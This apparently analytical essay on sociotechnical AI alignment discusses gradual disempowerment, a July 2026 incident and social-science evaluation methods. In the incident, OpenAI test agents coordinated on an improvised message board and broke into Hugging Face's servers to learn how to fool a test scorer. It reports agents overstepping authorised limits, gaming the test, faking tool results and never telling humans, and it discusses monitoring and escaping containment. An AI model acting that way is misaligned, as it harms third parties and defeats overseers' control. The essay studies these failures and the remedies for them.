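Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. He argues that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, the income goes to the people who own the machines. They can have AI invest for them, and they will still decide which films and ideas to pay for. If the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies have honest AI, it will warn them that they are about to lose control, and they will have strong reasons to agree on a way to stop it. Davidson concludes that the convincing scenarios either require misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a small elite. He guesses that a disaster in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either.

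He also argues that giving decisions to an aligned AI could be good for people, because people are often selfish and incompetent. He adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond with AI's help, whereas a coup may not.

The argument about ownership is strong against the claim that literally everyone loses power. It is less comforting to the other eight billion. A small elite that no longer needs workers or soldiers is most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, and it can come about with AI that perfectly obeys its owners. The owners' position is also less secure than it sounds. Someone who loses her savings can live on her wages, but someone with only dividends depends entirely on courts and police to protect her property. Formal authority can also outlast real power, as it has for British monarchs. (Davidson could reply that kings lost their power largely through wars and revolutions,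 which were hard to miss.)

Part of this disagreement is about what "misaligned" means. In his best case for the theory, Davidson imagines AI that doesn't seek power but flatters people and plays down distant risks. Competition rewards the companies that sell it, and people adopt ideologies that justify using it. Davidson would call that AI misaligned, but by Christiano's definition it might be aligned with an operator who wanted such a product.

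Jedlička, a sociologist, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues' account leaves out society's reaction. They describe many feedback loops that make the problem worse and hardly any that would slow it down. But people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight. Their expectations can also change what happens, as when depositors who wrongly believe a bank is failing make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore expects that the prospect of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrives.

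He is right that a smooth decline without serious conflict would be unusual. But he doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and Kulveit and colleagues have a reason to think it might not. Strikes and mutinies work because employers need workers and generals need troops. If AI removes that need, people's power to resist is greatest before most of them have lost anything. Beacock and colleagues' interviews hint slightly at this difficulty. Many participants felt personally stronger but worried about what AI would do to society, and few felt able to influence it ("I can't stop it," one said).

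### Measuring influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income and of major company decisions, how much money AI spends without supervision, and how much of what people read and watch is still made by other people. These figures would measure how much people still do, but not whether they still get what they want, which is the point in dispute. A pensioner, for example, does no paid work but can still have a vote that counts.

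Evidence about people's influence over institutions has to come from cases in which an institution could gain by ignoring people. Researchers could record what residents of many regions want from their governments, then track what the governments do as AI takes over work at different speeds. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments should become less responsive as their revenue depends less on people's work, even where the AI does everything its operators ask. If governments in those regions stayed responsive for a decade or more, that would cast serious doubt on their central claim. Oil states already offer a rough version of this test, though they differ from other countries in many ways besides oil.

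To decide between Kulveit and Davidson, researchers would also need to find out who can still reverse an AI's decisions. They could ask a company's workers, customers and owners to each challenge a decision made by its AI, and record who succeeded and what they had to give up. If only the owners succeeded, power would be concentrating as Davidson expects. If even the owners couldn't reverse a decision without losing the business to a competitor, that would support Kulveit's more radical account. These tests would have to start early, because a ministry can't easily go back to making a decision itself once it has lost the staff who used to make it.

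## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: a technical or an institutional failure

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time that month, but it learned what they were doing only after they had broken in. Two detailed reports describe the incident, so it is a good case for comparing technical, system and institutional explanations of the same failure.

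### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the trouble back to May. During a training run, an agent couldn't get a file it needed, so it used a storage service shared by many agents to leave a note asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and left their own. In late May an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, and saw agents on the internet when they shouldn't have been. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents' traffic brought the storage service down on 4 July. Staff rebuilt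 it, which erased the messages, and testing resumed on 7 July.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the following week. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task started a new message board by asking for help. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

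Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's own agents took control of one of its research clusters and set off an alert, and on 20 July OpenAI realised that they might be responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts, such as one in Fortune (2026), had said instead that the agents were looking for answers to the test. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But their instructions said they would fail if they got the flags any other way, and after reading the test's published paper they believed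 that a scorer would check their transcripts. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 gave learning about the scorer as a reason and 21 mentioned helping the other agents, according to an AI classification that the investigators had no time to check carefully.

OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts. The agents could have submitted the flags on the first day and passed, so the attack gained them nothing.

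### Agents that knew and went on

On the technical reading, OpenAI had trained models that could identify what the company wanted but did something else. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part, but hundreds carried on. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none did so.

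OpenAI had told the agents which route to use, so what it wanted was clear. The agents failed even Christiano's narrow test of alignment, since they were not trying to do what their operator wanted. The incident therefore differs from accidents in which every component meets its specification.

OpenAI's review of its training data explains some of the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing it broke into where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and got a high score. Data exchange between agents that were supposed to work separately also rose sharply. OpenAI believes this exchange grew out of teaching agents to work in teams.

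The problem also appeared outside ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during ordinary internal use, and the company paused access to it.

On this reading, the remedy is better training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes rewarding models that recognise a broken task, ask for clarification or stop, and training them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

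But the models' training can't explain why they behave so differently in other settings. After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments in which agents taking ExploitGym had the instructions and software that it gives its customers' models. Their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by as much as a hundredfold. If the agents had acted independently, a hundredfold drop would have left about 7 attackers instead of 700. Seven might still have been enough, since a single agent made both discoveries that got the attack started, though that agent would have had far less help.

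The same agent vetoed another agent's proposal to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access, because that would mean manipulating a real person. So training had not simply made these models indifferent to rules.

### A test that encouraged cheating

The system reading begins with the test. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

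$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

The agents rarely gave up, and those with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to end up on the board. OpenAI had in effect given thousands of agents a problem they couldn't solve and several days to work on it.

Contact between agents then made things worse. Of the 533 agents on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in. One agent stopped because it thought it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but continued after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. Vaid's experiments, in which agents copied cheats from their teammates, make it plausible that contact changed the agents' behaviour. The 90% figure is weaker evidence because most of the tens of thousands of agents running never joined the board, and many of those that did found it while looking for a way to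 cheat.

OpenAI switched off the safeguards that block hacking to measure what the models could do at their best. That reason doesn't apply to monitors that read an agent's reasoning and alert staff, since an alert would not have lowered a model's score. OpenAI already used such monitors elsewhere but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident.

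The people in the system also missed things, in much the same way as at Boeing. One team saw the message board in May and the on-call staff saw it in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the message board's significance.

The remedies here are stricter isolation, closer monitoring and clear authority to stop a test. OpenAI has adopted all three. In August it began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In October, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* reported that OpenAI now monitors every such training run and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

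Monitoring is probably the most important of these changes. OpenAI had tested its isolation beforehand, and the agents got past it using flaws nobody knew about, so the same thing could have happened to a careful company.

This reading still doesn't explain why the agents chose to break into another company to find out how the test was scored, which most people given an impossible exam question wouldn't do. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI ran the test without the monitors it already had.

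### Who bore the risk

The institutional reading explains the break-in by incentives. OpenAI benefited from the test, while Hugging Face and its users bore much of the risk without having agreed to it. California made a similar argument when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

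NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed attacks. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI company has identified. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

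So far the public evidence about incentives is thin. OpenAI resumed testing two days after it opened a security investigation, which may suggest haste, but no published document shows that managers accepted a known danger to save time. OpenAI also bore some of the consequences of its mistake, since it had to rebuild a research cluster, pause some training and postpone its largest planned training run.

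Other organisations have had similar incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, mentioned Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models. Those evaluators aren't competing to sell models, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation.

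The evidence that outside checks were missing is stronger. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the seven questions that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, and it could remove any non-public information from their report. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. It included whether the test had contributed, at OpenAI's request.

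Wijk and colleagues could not run the model behind most of the attack. With too much material to read in six days, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them far more data than it had at first, and they consider the exercise an excellent precedent. When the report appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the US board that investigates air crashes. METR itself wants companies to log such incidents and independent researchers to investigate or at least review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

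Liability is the other institutional remedy, and its effect depends on the amounts. California is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of the 700 agents against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $3.5 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size, though a court could count differently. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also seeking orders on monitoring and secure testing, which could matter more than the penalties.

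Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only asked them for information. The European Union can fine companies up to 3% of their yearly sales.

The EU's AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official told journalists the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes the test and affects the European market. If the official is right, the Commission can act after containment fails but can't demand better containment beforehand. The prospect of a large fine might still persuade a company to take precautions.

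### One chain of causes

The three readings mostly describe different parts of the same chain of causes. Training produced agents that were willing to cheat, the test gave them a motive and a way to meet, and OpenAI wasn't watching closely enough to stop them. Nobody outside the company had made it watch more closely. If the attack needed all of these conditions, removing any one of them would have prevented it, so evidence that one mattered doesn't rule out the others.

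The readings do differ on which remedy to rely on next time. Suppose a disaster happens only if agents are willing to attack, they escape and nobody notices. These conditions are not independent, because the same agents affect all three. A company therefore can't assume that making any one of them ten times less likely would make the disaster ten times less likely, and it can't simply choose the cheapest improvement. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked. These were small experiments aimed at the automatic scorer and not at people, but the same skill could help an agent deceive a monitor.

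Grietzer argues that reforming a company achieves little if the company can't control its AI, and the point also applies to pressure from courts and regulators. But in July OpenAI had a method that would probably have helped and did not use it. The company did not need a new invention to catch the attack, which is good evidence that the failure was not purely technical. The case doesn't show that monitoring will be enough for models that are better at hiding what they do.

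An experiment could separate the technical and system readings. Researchers would run the internal model in a sealed copy of the test, with and without impossible tasks, contact between agents, and the instructions used for customers. If agents working alone on solvable tasks still tried to break out, the model's training would be the main problem. If they tried only when given impossible tasks and contact with other agents, the design of the test would matter more. OpenAI has restricted access to the model, so researchers would have to persuade the company to run it again under strict controls.

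The institutional reading needs different evidence, such as whom the team told about the message board in May and what the on-call staff considered before they let the run continue in June. The lawsuit may force OpenAI to disclose this. The 80 losses of control would also be easier to interpret with the total number of tests and comparable figures from organisations under less commercial pressure.

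OpenAI's future safety record alone will not settle whether the failure was technical or institutional, because the company changed its training, isolation, monitoring and emergency procedures at about the same time. Even several years without an incident would not show which change had worked.

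## What social science can add to alignment research

The third disagreement is about whether social science gives alignment researchers usable methods or only criticism of their existing ones. Someone can accept that Boeing's regulator and the hospital's protocol mattered and still doubt that a psychologist or sociologist could help a developer train or test a model.

### People as judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI made an early argument for hiring social scientists. Their argument started from OpenAI's plans to ask people many questions about what they wanted and train AI on the answers. If people answer badly, better machine learning will only reproduce their bad answers more faithfully.

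Their main example was "debate", a proposed training method in which two AIs argue for different answers and a person judges who won. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth, so a judge can reach correct answers she could not have found alone. But the AIs might also learn to exploit her biases. Irving and Askell guessed that debate would improve judges' verdicts if their ability was above some threshold and worsen them if it was below. Majority voting works in a similar way. If 11 judges each have a 60% chance of being right and they err independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time, but that falls to about 25% if each has only a 40% chance.

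AI could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the AIs. In one prototype, two debaters saw a picture and argued about whether it showed a cat or a dog. The judge couldn't see the picture, but each debater could reveal one pixel. The honest debater usually won these informal games. In a debate about theoretical computer science, however, a layperson who was present throughout misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate a judge could ask questions, and all the judges identified the honest debater. These were illustrations, not proper experiments, but they suggest that the rules of a debate can matter as much as the debaters.

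Irving and Askell announced that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists. AI can now argue fluently, so researchers no longer need people to argue in its place. They still need to know how good the human judges are, especially on tasks like spotting fake hotel reviews, where the AI usually does better than people.

Irving and Askell expected findings about people to outlast any particular training method, writing that "the algorithms may change; humans will not." But those findings may not hold if AI changes what people believe and want, as Carroll and colleagues argue. For example, a person whose judgment researchers have tested may judge differently after a year of using a persuasive assistant.

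### What researchers leave unspecified

Researchers who want AI to behave in socially desirable ways need to say what they mean by that. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, checked how often they do. They began with 37,260 entries published since 2022 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research. Of these, 34,135 had English abstracts, and 1,089 matched at least two of seven keywords, such as "moral" and "preferences". They then sorted the papers by topic and removed those on subjects such as medicine and code generation, which left 790. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts and found 497 papers about alignment. They judged that 291 of these had a social side, and 281 of the 291 dealt only with text.

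The annotators then labelled what each of the 281 papers was trying to align. The most frequent label was "underspecified", with 69 papers (about a quarter), followed by "safety", with 62. Some of the 69 may state their target clearly after the abstract, so this figure probably overstates the problem. But Dönmez and Falenska also read many papers closely, including all 66 about values, morality or culture. They report that researchers rarely used theory to justify their design choices and often left unclear whose judgements the model was supposed to match. They don't say how many papers had each fault, and other fields may do better.

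Researchers add to the confusion by using "values", "norms" and "morals" interchangeably. Suppose a developer has to decide whether an AI office assistant that drafts emails should add a line saying that an AI wrote them. A *value* is a broad goal that people carry from one situation to another, such as honesty. A *norm* is an expectation about how people in a particular role or setting should behave, which others enforce through approval and disapproval. This office might have a norm of disclosing AI help to clients but not to colleagues. A *moral judgement* classes an act as right or wrong and justifies blame, such as the claim that hiding the AI's part is a form of lying.

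Dönmez and Falenska consider the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms especially relevant. On her account, people prefer to follow a norm only if they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should. If 80% of the office's staff say that people ought to disclose AI help, but only 20% expect their colleagues to do it, the staff share a value but the office has no working norm. Training the assistant on the survey will make it disclose AI help, while training it on the office's old emails will make it keep quiet.

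Researchers could test why staff disclose by telling half of them that most of their colleagues do and the other half that few do, as long as both statements are true of some group of colleagues. People whose behaviour depends on what they were told are following a norm. Those who disclose either way are probably acting on a moral conviction, and are likely to object if the assistant doesn't disclose.

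The assistant will also change the expectations it is supposed to follow. If it writes half the office's emails and never adds the line, staff will correctly expect most emails to lack it, and the developer will be helping to create that norm.

This analysis gives the developer specific questions to ask, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should disclose. Dönmez and Falenska say that social science can explain which kind of standard someone is using but not which standard should govern, and they warn that existing norms can encode exclusion or domination. Richer models of value, such as the one Edelman and colleagues propose, could record people's reasons along with their answers, but someone would still have to choose between those reasons.

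### Checking a measurement

Once a developer has a target, she needs to measure how close the model comes to it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, point out that social scientists have spent over fifty years measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and democracy. Fairness and harmfulness are similarly hard to measure because they are abstract and people disagree about what they mean.

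Their example is a test of how often a model produces text that demeans social groups. Researchers first turn the vague idea into an explicit definition. They choose the groups and list signs a reader could find in a text, such as comparing a group to animals or a disease. Next they build the instruments, including instructions for the people who will count the signs and a rule for adding up the counts. Then they apply these to a sample of the model's output.

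According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often go straight from a vague concept to the instruments for measuring it. Two widely used tests of stereotyping relied on crowdworkers but gave them only a general definition. The workers had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group was a stereotype, and they may have disagreed. A more specific written definition also lets more people take part, since someone who can't read a scoring program can still object to the signs the definition lists.

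Researchers have no set of correct answers about what is "demeaning" to check the test against. They instead collect several kinds of evidence about the test's validity, meaning whether it measures what it is supposed to.

| Kind of validity | Question | What researchers might find |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look reasonable? | A colleague notices that the list of signs omits common slurs |
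| Content | Does the test cover the important parts of the idea, and only those? | People with disabilities object that calling them "inspirational" can be demeaning too |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other good measures of the same thing? | A program trained to find the same signs gives very different counts |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things? | Any angry text gets a high score, whoever it is about |
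| Hypothesis | Does it confirm what people already know? | High-scoring answers draw no more complaints than others |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts outside the test? | Scores are no higher when the user's question mentions one of the groups |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | A filter based on the test blocks members of a group who want help writing about their own lives |

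These checks help interpret the experiments on groups of AI agents. Shen and colleagues checked convergent validity by having both people and AI graders rate the consultants' proposals. The collusion scale that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used in their simulated market has weaker content validity as a measure of harm to customers.

A test result also applies only to the kind of use sampled. A developer needs to sample ordinary conversations to learn what typical users will encounter, and attacks to build defences. OpenAI's agents attacked infrastructure far less often under the instructions it gives customers' models, so the rate in one setting would have been a badly misleading estimate of the rate in the other. Sampling is harder before release, because there are no real users yet and people's questions depend on the model's previous answers.

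Wallach and colleagues do not show that developers who follow this procedure make better decisions, and they admit that social scientists have often understood a problem better without improving policy. But the procedure gives developers a method, and much of it requires little more than writing down assumptions and asking the right people to read them.

### From the model to its users

A valid measurement of a model can still leave out the people who use it. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) therefore drew on Leveson's work on accidents to propose testing AI in three layers, in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. The first layer is capability, or what the model and its components do. The second is human interaction, or what happens to people who use the AI. The third is systemic impact, or how the AI affects society, the economy and the environment.

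Take false information, which is also their example. Suppose model A gives false answers 2% of the time but words them so confidently that readers catch only a tenth of them. Model B gives false answers 4% of the time but indicates how confident it is, and readers catch 70%. Model A scores better on a capability test, but its readers end up believing a false answer 1.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for model B's readers, so a test with people would rank model B higher. Whether these mistakes then damage public knowledge depends on factors neither test measures, such as whether people have a newspaper or fact-checker they trust.

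Weidinger and colleagues collected all the evaluations they knew of up to October 2023. Most tested only the model, and very few studied its users or its wider effects. There were gaps even in the evaluation of well-covered risks. Of 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups, 17% dealt with stereotypes about men's and women's jobs, while many left out age, religion, disability and class.

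Researchers have since done much more work on human interaction, including the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled and Sharma and colleagues' study of conversations with Claude. They have made less progress on wider effects. Kulveit and colleagues have suggested indicators of people's influence over institutions, but it is much harder to show that such indicators are valid.

Developers publish little even about effects they could measure before release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studied 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 later sources. It looked at seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of data labellers. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and on bias and environmental impact it had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias and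 harmful content more thoroughly, but only developers can say with authority where their data came from or what they paid for labour. A 2026 version of the paper, with 248 third-party sources, found the same split between developers and outside researchers.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed developers, who said they often gave such disclosures low priority unless disclosing helped sell the product or satisfy a regulator. If that is typical, the main obstacle to better evaluation is developers' lack of incentive, which a better questionnaire won't change.

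### A number for misalignment

Most evaluations compare a model with one standard, but the people and machines in a sociotechnical system often have different goals. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) adapts a measure of how controversial a topic is within a population. The adapted measure covers people and AI systems together and gives a separate score for each "problem area", because two agents can agree about one thing and disagree about another.

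Suppose there are $n$ agents. For each pair, $c_{ij}$ is the probability that their goals in the area are incompatible, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are how much each of them cares about it. The misalignment in that area is

$$M = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\sqrt{w_i w_j}.$$

This is the average conflict over all pairs, with less weight on conflicts that one side hardly cares about. The overall score is the average of the scores for each area.

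Kierans and colleagues use the example of a shop whose app recommends products. The agents are a customer, the retailer and the recommender system. When the customer orders groceries, all three want much the same thing. Late at night, when the app offers her discounted household goods, she wants to avoid impulse buying (weight 0.6), the retailer wants to clear its stock (0.7), and the recommender wants to maximise the value of her basket (1.0). The three pairs contribute as follows:

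- customer and retailer: $0.5 \times \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.7} \approx 0.32$
- customer and recommender: $0.9 \times \sqrt{0.6 \times 1.0} \approx 0.70$
- retailer and recommender: $0.3 \times \sqrt{0.7 \times 1.0} \approx 0.25$

The average is 0.42, compared with 0.09 for groceries, and the overall score is 0.26. The separate pairs are more informative than the average, and they suggest that the main problem is between the customer and the recommender. The recommender doesn't seem to fully serve the retailer either, which makes sense if customers return what they regret buying.

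The average can be seriously misleading. Suppose the shop has 998 customers, all exactly like the first one. Almost every pair now consists of two customers, who don't conflict with each other, so misalignment over household goods falls from 0.42 to about 0.002. Yet the app treats each customer as badly as before. Kierans and colleagues mention that researchers could count some agents more heavily, but advise against it because they want the measure to promote fairness. Here, counting everyone equally makes the customers' problem almost disappear from the average. Reporting the conflict between customers and the recommender separately would avoid this.

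Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the measure leaves out power. The retailer can change the recommender, while the customer can only close the app. Swapping their positions would leave the score the same. The measure also does not account for goals that help each other, and it describes a single moment, though researchers can repeat it over time.

Even repeated scores would not show whether a group had agreed on the right thing. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), agents running on the same language model repeatedly chose between two opinions while influencing one another. Some groups that would have settled on one opinion from an even split settled on the other when enough agents started with it. If the two opinions exclude each other and everyone cares fully, Kierans and colleagues' score is about 0.5 for an evenly divided group and falls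 to zero as the group reaches consensus, whichever opinion wins. The score would therefore record growing alignment even as the group moved away from what its members would otherwise have chosen.

The numbers that go into the formula need checking too. Kierans and colleagues assigned the conflict values in the shop example themselves. In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) note that agents can disagree because they represent the same thing differently or because they evaluate it differently. The nurse and the triage AI may both want to treat urgent patients first but differ over what makes a patient urgent, and a list of their goals would not show that conflict.

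A researcher could test the measure's predictive validity by scoring many kinds of purchase and checking whether customers return more goods where the score is high. Until someone does this, the formula can help organise an argument about who is in conflict with whom, but developers shouldn't use the overall score to decide whether a system is aligned.

### Can the methods keep up?

Social science is often slow. A researcher who follows chatbot users for a year may finish after the developer has replaced the chatbot. But defining and validating a test takes researchers much longer than running it, and once they have a test, they can reuse it on each new model. AI can also do much of the reading if people check its work, as it did for Vaccaro and colleagues and for Sharma and colleagues.

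Some findings may also be wrong. Many well-known results in psychology have failed to replicate, and a developer who built a product on one would be worse off than if they had never heard of it. The usual remedies are larger samples, plans published in advance and independent repetition. These are fairly easy in experiments on AI agents, such as Vaid's. Experiments on people are more expensive, so developers should give little weight to a single small study. Irving and Askell add that developers may not need an exact figure, because a finding that one form of debate works better than another is more likely to hold for future AI than a finding that it works 90% of the time.

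The most serious objection is that findings about people, or about today's AI, may not apply to systems unlike any that researchers have studied. Wallach and colleagues themselves warn against giving AI tests designed for people and assuming that the scores mean the same thing. Findings may not even carry over from one model to another, as with the copied cheats in Vaid's experiments. Irving and Askell worried most that an experiment would suggest a method is safe and the method would later fail with more capable AI.

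This objection is strong against borrowing social science's conclusions but much weaker against borrowing its methods. Srinivasan and colleagues took a hypothesis, diffusion of responsibility, from research on people and then tested how well it explained the behaviour of AI teams. Researchers can't run such an experiment on a system that doesn't exist yet, but technical researchers face the same limit.

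"Sociotechnical" can also become a label that guides no decision. A company could add the word to a report and interview a few users without changing the model or its release date. The word is not yet common in computational linguistics, where Dönmez and Falenska found it in only four abstracts. Their remedy for the vague papers they reviewed would also work for the label. Anyone who claims to align a system should state what behaviour they want, by what standard and for whom. A hospital that did this for its triage AI would have to choose openly between the manager's interests and the patients'.

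### A test with developers

Some good methods therefore exist, but it is much less clear that they change what developers do. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* reports that pre-release tests increasingly shape decisions about releasing the most advanced models. It traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 developers' reports and found that developers ran 68% of them internally. Some of the outside evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. These findings show who runs and pays for the tests, but not which tests changed a decision or whether any of those tests involved users.

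An experiment could test whether results from real users change which version of a model a developer releases. Developers often choose among several versions before a release. Researchers would test these versions with real users, measuring, for example, how many people came to believe something false or later regretted following the model's advice. In a random half of these decisions, the developer would get the results along with its usual tests. In the other half, the researchers would withhold the results until the developer had chosen, unless the results revealed a serious danger.

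The methods would have proved useful if developers who had the results chose the version that was better for users more often than developers who didn't, and if those users were still better off three months after the release. If having the results raised the share of such choices from 50% to 80%, about 80 decisions would usually be enough to detect the difference, though several companies would have to take part to reach that number. If developers chose the same versions with or without the results, the tests might still be valid, but they would serve only as criticism.

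In that case, researchers should repeat the experiment where a regulator requires developers to explain why they rejected the version that was better for users. Reuel and colleagues' interviews suggest that this requirement could change the result. As an easier first step, developers could state next to each evaluation in their reports which decision it changed.
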